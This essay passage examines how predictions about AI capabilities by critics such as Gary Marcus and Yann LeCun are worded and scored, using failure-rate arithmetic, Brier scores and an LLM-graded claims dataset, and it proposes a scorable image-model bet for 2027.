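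| LeCun, 2022: text will never teach a machine that objects move with a table | Never | Asking chatbots | Almost certainly wrong |
| Bender, 2023: hallucination "isn't fixable" | Never | None agreed | Open |
| Marcus, 2022: GPT-4 won't beat Cicero at Diplomacy "without external aids" | One design | No published match | No score |
| Marcus, 2023: GPT-5 will hallucinate if it is just a bigger model with more data | One design | GPT-5 had reasoning training too | Condition not met |
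| Chollet, 2024: more computing power would not have got GPT-4 through ARC-AGI-1 | One design | Nobody has built that model | Plausible, untested |

These twelve predictions are a selection, so the table doesn't give an overall success rate for critics. But predictions worded in some ways come true much more easily than others, regardless of who is right about AI.

### Named items and classes of tasks

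Predictions that models will fail a specific prompt usually turn out wrong. Critics pick a prompt because a model has just got it wrong, and an unreliable model will get some of those prompts right on a second attempt without having improved. Once the prompt is public, the right answer may also get into the training data. For the same reasons, a later success is weak evidence about the ability the critic had in mind.

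Optimists have made this mistake too. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a professor at Stanford's business school, used a classic test for young children and reported that GPT-3 could work out what other people believe. In a typical version, a girl puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, somebody moves the toy, and the child has to say where the girl will look for it. Marcus and Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM that scientific papers had cited the two original studies more than 11,000 times and that at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. Psychologists can safely reuse the test on three-year-olds because they haven't read about it, but GPT-3's training data included all of Wikipedia.

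In one slightly altered problem, a reader called Anne leaves a bookmark in *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and Mark moves it while she is away. ChatGPT failed to infer that Anne would expect to find it where she had left it. It also had her resume reading at page 60, even though moving the bookmark did not change how much she had read. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, found that small changes to Kosinski's own problems could also make GPT-3 fail.

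Marcus and Davis called it a fallacy to equate an ability with one particular test. They thought a wrong answer to a simple question reveals a gap in a model's understanding, but that comparing two flawed models takes many more questions. So the bookmark story is good evidence against Kosinski's conclusion, but a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT.

A prediction about a class of tasks can be tested on any number of new examples and can easily turn out true or false, but it needs to specify which tasks it covers. "Language models can't multiply" was true of GPT-4 for five-digit numbers, but GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. If the prediction doesn't specify the size of the numbers, a critic can keep it true for years by switching to longer ones.

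Pinker defended Marcus and Davis's habit of moving on to new examples. He wrote that scientists shouldn't tie an empirical question to one permanent test, because they need more sensitive tests as they learn more. That is a good way to study how language models work, but a model's failure on a harder test doesn't make an old prediction about an easier one correct. Each new test therefore needs its own dated prediction.

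### "Failures will be easy to find"

Predictions that models will still be unreliable nearly always come true. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the prompts that somebody tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

On their deliberately hard list, Davis and Marcus recorded failure rates of 45% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 40% in 2022. At the first rate, five tries give a 95% chance of finding a failure, and at the second, six tries do. Compare a model that fails 20% of the time with a much better one that fails 1% of the time:

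p = 20%, ten tries: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

p = 1%, three hundred tries: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The better model fails one-twentieth as often, but a tester who keeps going will still almost certainly find a failure. At two minutes a prompt, 300 tries take ten hours. The prediction that "failures are easy to find" can therefore stay true even when the failure rate falls twentyfold, unless it specifies the number of tries. Testers can also find failures faster than the formula suggests, because one failure often gives them an idea for the next.

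The bet that Marcus offered Alexander in 2022, on finding "lots of examples" of failures in GPT-4 within a day, did not define "lots". In the same post, Marcus suggested a better measure, failures per attempt, when he allowed that GPT-4 might produce "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" than GPT-3. If the bet had required at least ten failures in 300 attempts, Marcus would have had about a 93% chance of winning against a model that failed 5% of the time, and about a 0.1% chance against a model that failed 1% of the time.

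A critic's evidence can be stronger when the failures took only a few tries to find. Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that OpenAI's refusal to give them access had limited them to a small sample, but said many major problems were "immediately evident" anyway. However, they had already dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well, so nobody knows how many tries the failures took.

Some forecasters leave the standard open on purpose. *GPT-4 prediction*, a post from before the model's release, forecast that businesses would use GPT-4 for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, "in roughly the same amounts". Its writer did not want to "operationalize this idea too much" and hoped that readers knew what it meant. The post gave two examples of what would count against the forecast: good, publishable novels and all the usual work of a junior programmer. GPT-4 could do neither on its own,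 but businesses used it far more than they had used GPT-3. The forecast was therefore roughly right about the kind of work and wrong about the amount. Because the post had no rule for combining the two, its writer and a critic could each claim to be right.

### "Never" and "by itself"

A prediction that models will never do something can be proven wrong but not right, so more of these predictions will fail the longer people keep building models. A deadline would give critics a chance to be proven right. If LeCun had said that no model trained only on text would pass a set of new questions about objects on tables by 2025, he could have been proven right.

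Claims about one design have the opposite problem, because companies keep changing their designs. In June 2022, Marcus wrote that large language models were "on their own, inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world. He made an exception for models combined with symbolic systems and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." Testing this claim would require a leading model with no additions, but a company that can improve its product by adding a search engine or a code interpreter has little reason to sell it without them. As a result, fewer models each year could be used to refute the claim, even if it is false.

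Limiting a prediction to the model alone is legitimate, since researchers often want to know which part of a system is responsible for an ability. But it makes the prediction less useful to someone who only wants to know what next year's chatbot will be able to do. The simplest solution is to make two predictions, one about the model alone and one about the whole product. That would also have avoided much of the argument over whether reasoning models count as language models.

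### Scoring with probabilities

Few of these predictions came with a probability, so a reader can't tell which ones the critic was nearly certain of. The usual way to grade forecasts that do have one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all the forecasts:

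Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that a critic makes seven predictions and gives each one a 90% chance:

all seven come true: 0.1² = 0.01

four come true: (4 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.35

The critic is right four times out of seven but still scores worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, because misses at 90% confidence carry a large penalty. A critic who said 60% would score 0.25 with the same four successes, and 0.16 if all seven predictions came true.

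Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating confidence or doubt makes the expected score worse.

At the end of his 2022 list, Marcus wrote that if all seven predictions about GPT-4 proved correct, he hoped the field would realise that it was time to move on. Even if each prediction had a 90% chance of being correct and they were independent, all seven would come true only 48% of the time. If he had given each prediction a probability, a single miss would have lowered his score without making the whole list count as a failure.

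Leaving out probabilities sometimes hurt Marcus. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%, and in March Marcus predicted that it wouldn't arrive by then or would disappoint. If he had given it a 20% chance of arriving, his Brier score on that question would have been 0.04, against 0.58 for the market's January price. Comparing forecasters on the same questions also deals with the main weakness of the Brier score, which is that anybody can get a good score by forecasting easy things.

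Marcus gave his 2025 predictions labels such as "high confidence". He counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. His score for those 17 is about 0.06 if "high" meant 90%, and 0.11 if it meant 70%.

Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, gave a percentage for each of five forecasts. He was 97% confident that before 2030 there would be a language model significantly better than those of 2022, "by Gary Marcus' admission". Naming an opponent as the judge was a good way to prevent an argument, and Marcus more or less settled the question when he called GPT-4 "legitimately amazing". But it was an easy forecast. His 66% forecast of a model that makes "few or no embarrassing errors" before 2030 will score 0.12 if it comes true and 0.44 if it doesn't, but two graders who disagree about what is embarrassing could score it differently for the same model.

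### Which model, how many attempts and whose judgement

Even with clear wording, the tester can change the score. Take a model that gets a certain question right 70% of the time:

right on a single attempt: 70%

right at least once in ten attempts: over 99.99%

right all ten times: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

An optimist could honestly publish the second figure and a critic the third. The picture bet used something close to the second, since one correct image out of ten was enough. The third is closer to what matters for someone who wants to rely on the model without checking its work.

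The choice of model matters as much as the wording. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, complained that Marcus was criticising AI for mistakes that better models no longer made. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state's population, area and median household income. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and the table left out some states. Todd gave the same request to o1, which cost him $20 a month, and got all 50. Adding a column for population density also seemed to work.

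Todd's check was quick. Marcus had also asked how many vowels there were in the names of Canadian provinces, but Todd, who wrote that he was running out of patience, asked about American states instead. He accepted that his tables probably still contained some mistakes. He had mainly checked that the errors Marcus reported were gone, so his test, like Alexander's rerun of GPT-3's old failures, could miss other errors.

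He still had a good point, because Marcus had drawn a conclusion about the prospects for artificial general intelligence, and a free product is poor evidence for that when a much better model is on sale. The free version would have been the right one to test if Marcus had been writing about what most people get from a chatbot. Even when critics agree to test the strongest model, someone has to decide how much to spend. The early version of o3 that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 cost an estimated $4,560 a task.

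Testers also need to say whether the model could run code or search the web, or readers can't compare their results with anybody else's.

Scores also depend on what the marker considers a sensible answer, and people don't always agree on that. Surge AI asked 15 of its workers to finish Marcus and Davis's story about a lawyer with stained trousers and a bathing suit. At least one had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, as GPT-3 had done in its ending. The story describes the bathing suit as stylish and expensive French couture, so a person may take the story for the start of a comedy. If some people write what GPT-3 wrote, the prompt is a doubtful test of whether GPT-3 knows how lawyers dress. Testers can easily check for this by giving their questions to a few people first.

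In Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis advised testers to avoid famous brain-teasers and trick questions that would fool a ten-year-old. They also recommended repeating questions in other languages, because a model that solves a problem in English but fails it in another language it knows may not understand the problem very well. They asked AI companies to let users mark a question to keep it out of the training data, which would have made most of the critics' old lists far more useful today.

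### 2,218 claims, graded by language models

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, March 2026) is the largest attempt to grade a critic. It reports on 2,218 claims extracted from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims based on how things stood on 2 March 2026. The claims and verdicts are on GitHub in the marcus-claims-dataset repository.

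According to a copy of a Hacker News discussion on Frontpage, the main results come from Claude alone. As a cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared those with AI companies' documents. Claude marked 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. In davegoldblatt's view, Marcus did best on specific technical faults and worst on the idea that deep learning is "hitting a wall", which Marcus repeated more often as the evidence against it grew.

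One reader of the discussion asked why Claude had supported the claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths. In reply, davegoldblatt mentioned official investigations and documented crashes, but admitted that the dataset contained no such evidence for this or any other claim. Without it, he wrote, the dataset was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

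Many of the claims aren't predictions. Claude marked Marcus's statement that "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" as supported, but it isn't evidence of his foresight. Repetition also distorts the totals. A writer who says 99 times that chatbots make mistakes, and once that the industry will collapse by Christmas, would score 99% even though the only claim a reader could have acted on was wrong. One reader suggested linking the claims, so that a true one would count for less when Marcus used it to argue for a false one.

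The verdicts on the bubble are also doubtful, because they depend on whether Marcus ever said when the crash would come, a question another reader raised. If he gave no date, the absence of a crash by March 2026 doesn't contradict his claim, and the fair verdict is that nobody knows yet. He wouldn't deserve credit for the claim either.

Relying on a single language model as the judge is also risky. Lenz, a fact-checking company, had five AI systems rate about 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same rating 65% of the time. For 34% of the claims, the systems' ratings were at least two steps apart, such as "true" and "misleading". A later study by Lenz used recent claims to avoid any whose verdicts the models might have seen. By contrast, people have been arguing about Marcus's claims online for years, so Claude may have learned which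 side usually wins those arguments.

A smaller project would be more convincing. Someone could draw claims at random until they had 100 predictions, then have one admirer and one opponent of Marcus grade them separately, with a source for every verdict. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time. The predictions the graders scored differently would show which wordings led to disagreement.

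### A forecast that both sides could score

Marcus's forecast about pictures is worth repairing because it is still open. He predicted that at the end of 2027, clear failures of compositionality, "evident even to a teenager", would still be easy to find. Here is a version that he and Alexander could both score:

*On 1 December 2027, Marcus gives a referee 100 new descriptions of pictures that he has not tried on any model. Each has at most 30 words and says how three to five objects are arranged. Alexander may reject any that a competent illustrator could not draw, and Marcus replaces those. The referee enters each description once, unchanged, into the image model at the top of Arena's ranking that day, using the best paid version with all its usual tools. Three fifteen-year-olds then compare every picture with its description. A picture fails if at least two of them point out the same wrong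 object, number or arrangement. Marcus is right if ten or more pictures fail.*

Ten failures in 100 is a reasonable reading of "easy to find". At that rate, somebody who tries ten descriptions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, and trying 22 raises the chance to 90%. Marcus writes the descriptions because his claim is about people who go looking for failures, but he can't keep adding more until he finds enough failures. Luck would matter mostly if the model's true failure rate was close to 10%. A model with a 5% rate would produce ten or more failures only about 3% of the time, and a model with a 20% rate would almost always do so.

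Marcus might object that a language model could rewrite his descriptions before the image model draws them, or that other software could correct the images afterward. The referee could then run the same 100 descriptions again with those features turned off, to test a separate forecast about the image model alone.

Before the test, each man would also write down how likely he thinks it is that at least ten pictures will fail. Suppose Marcus says 90% and Alexander says 40%. If 14 pictures fail, Marcus scores 0.01 and Alexander 0.36. If six fail, Marcus scores 0.81 and Alexander 0.16.
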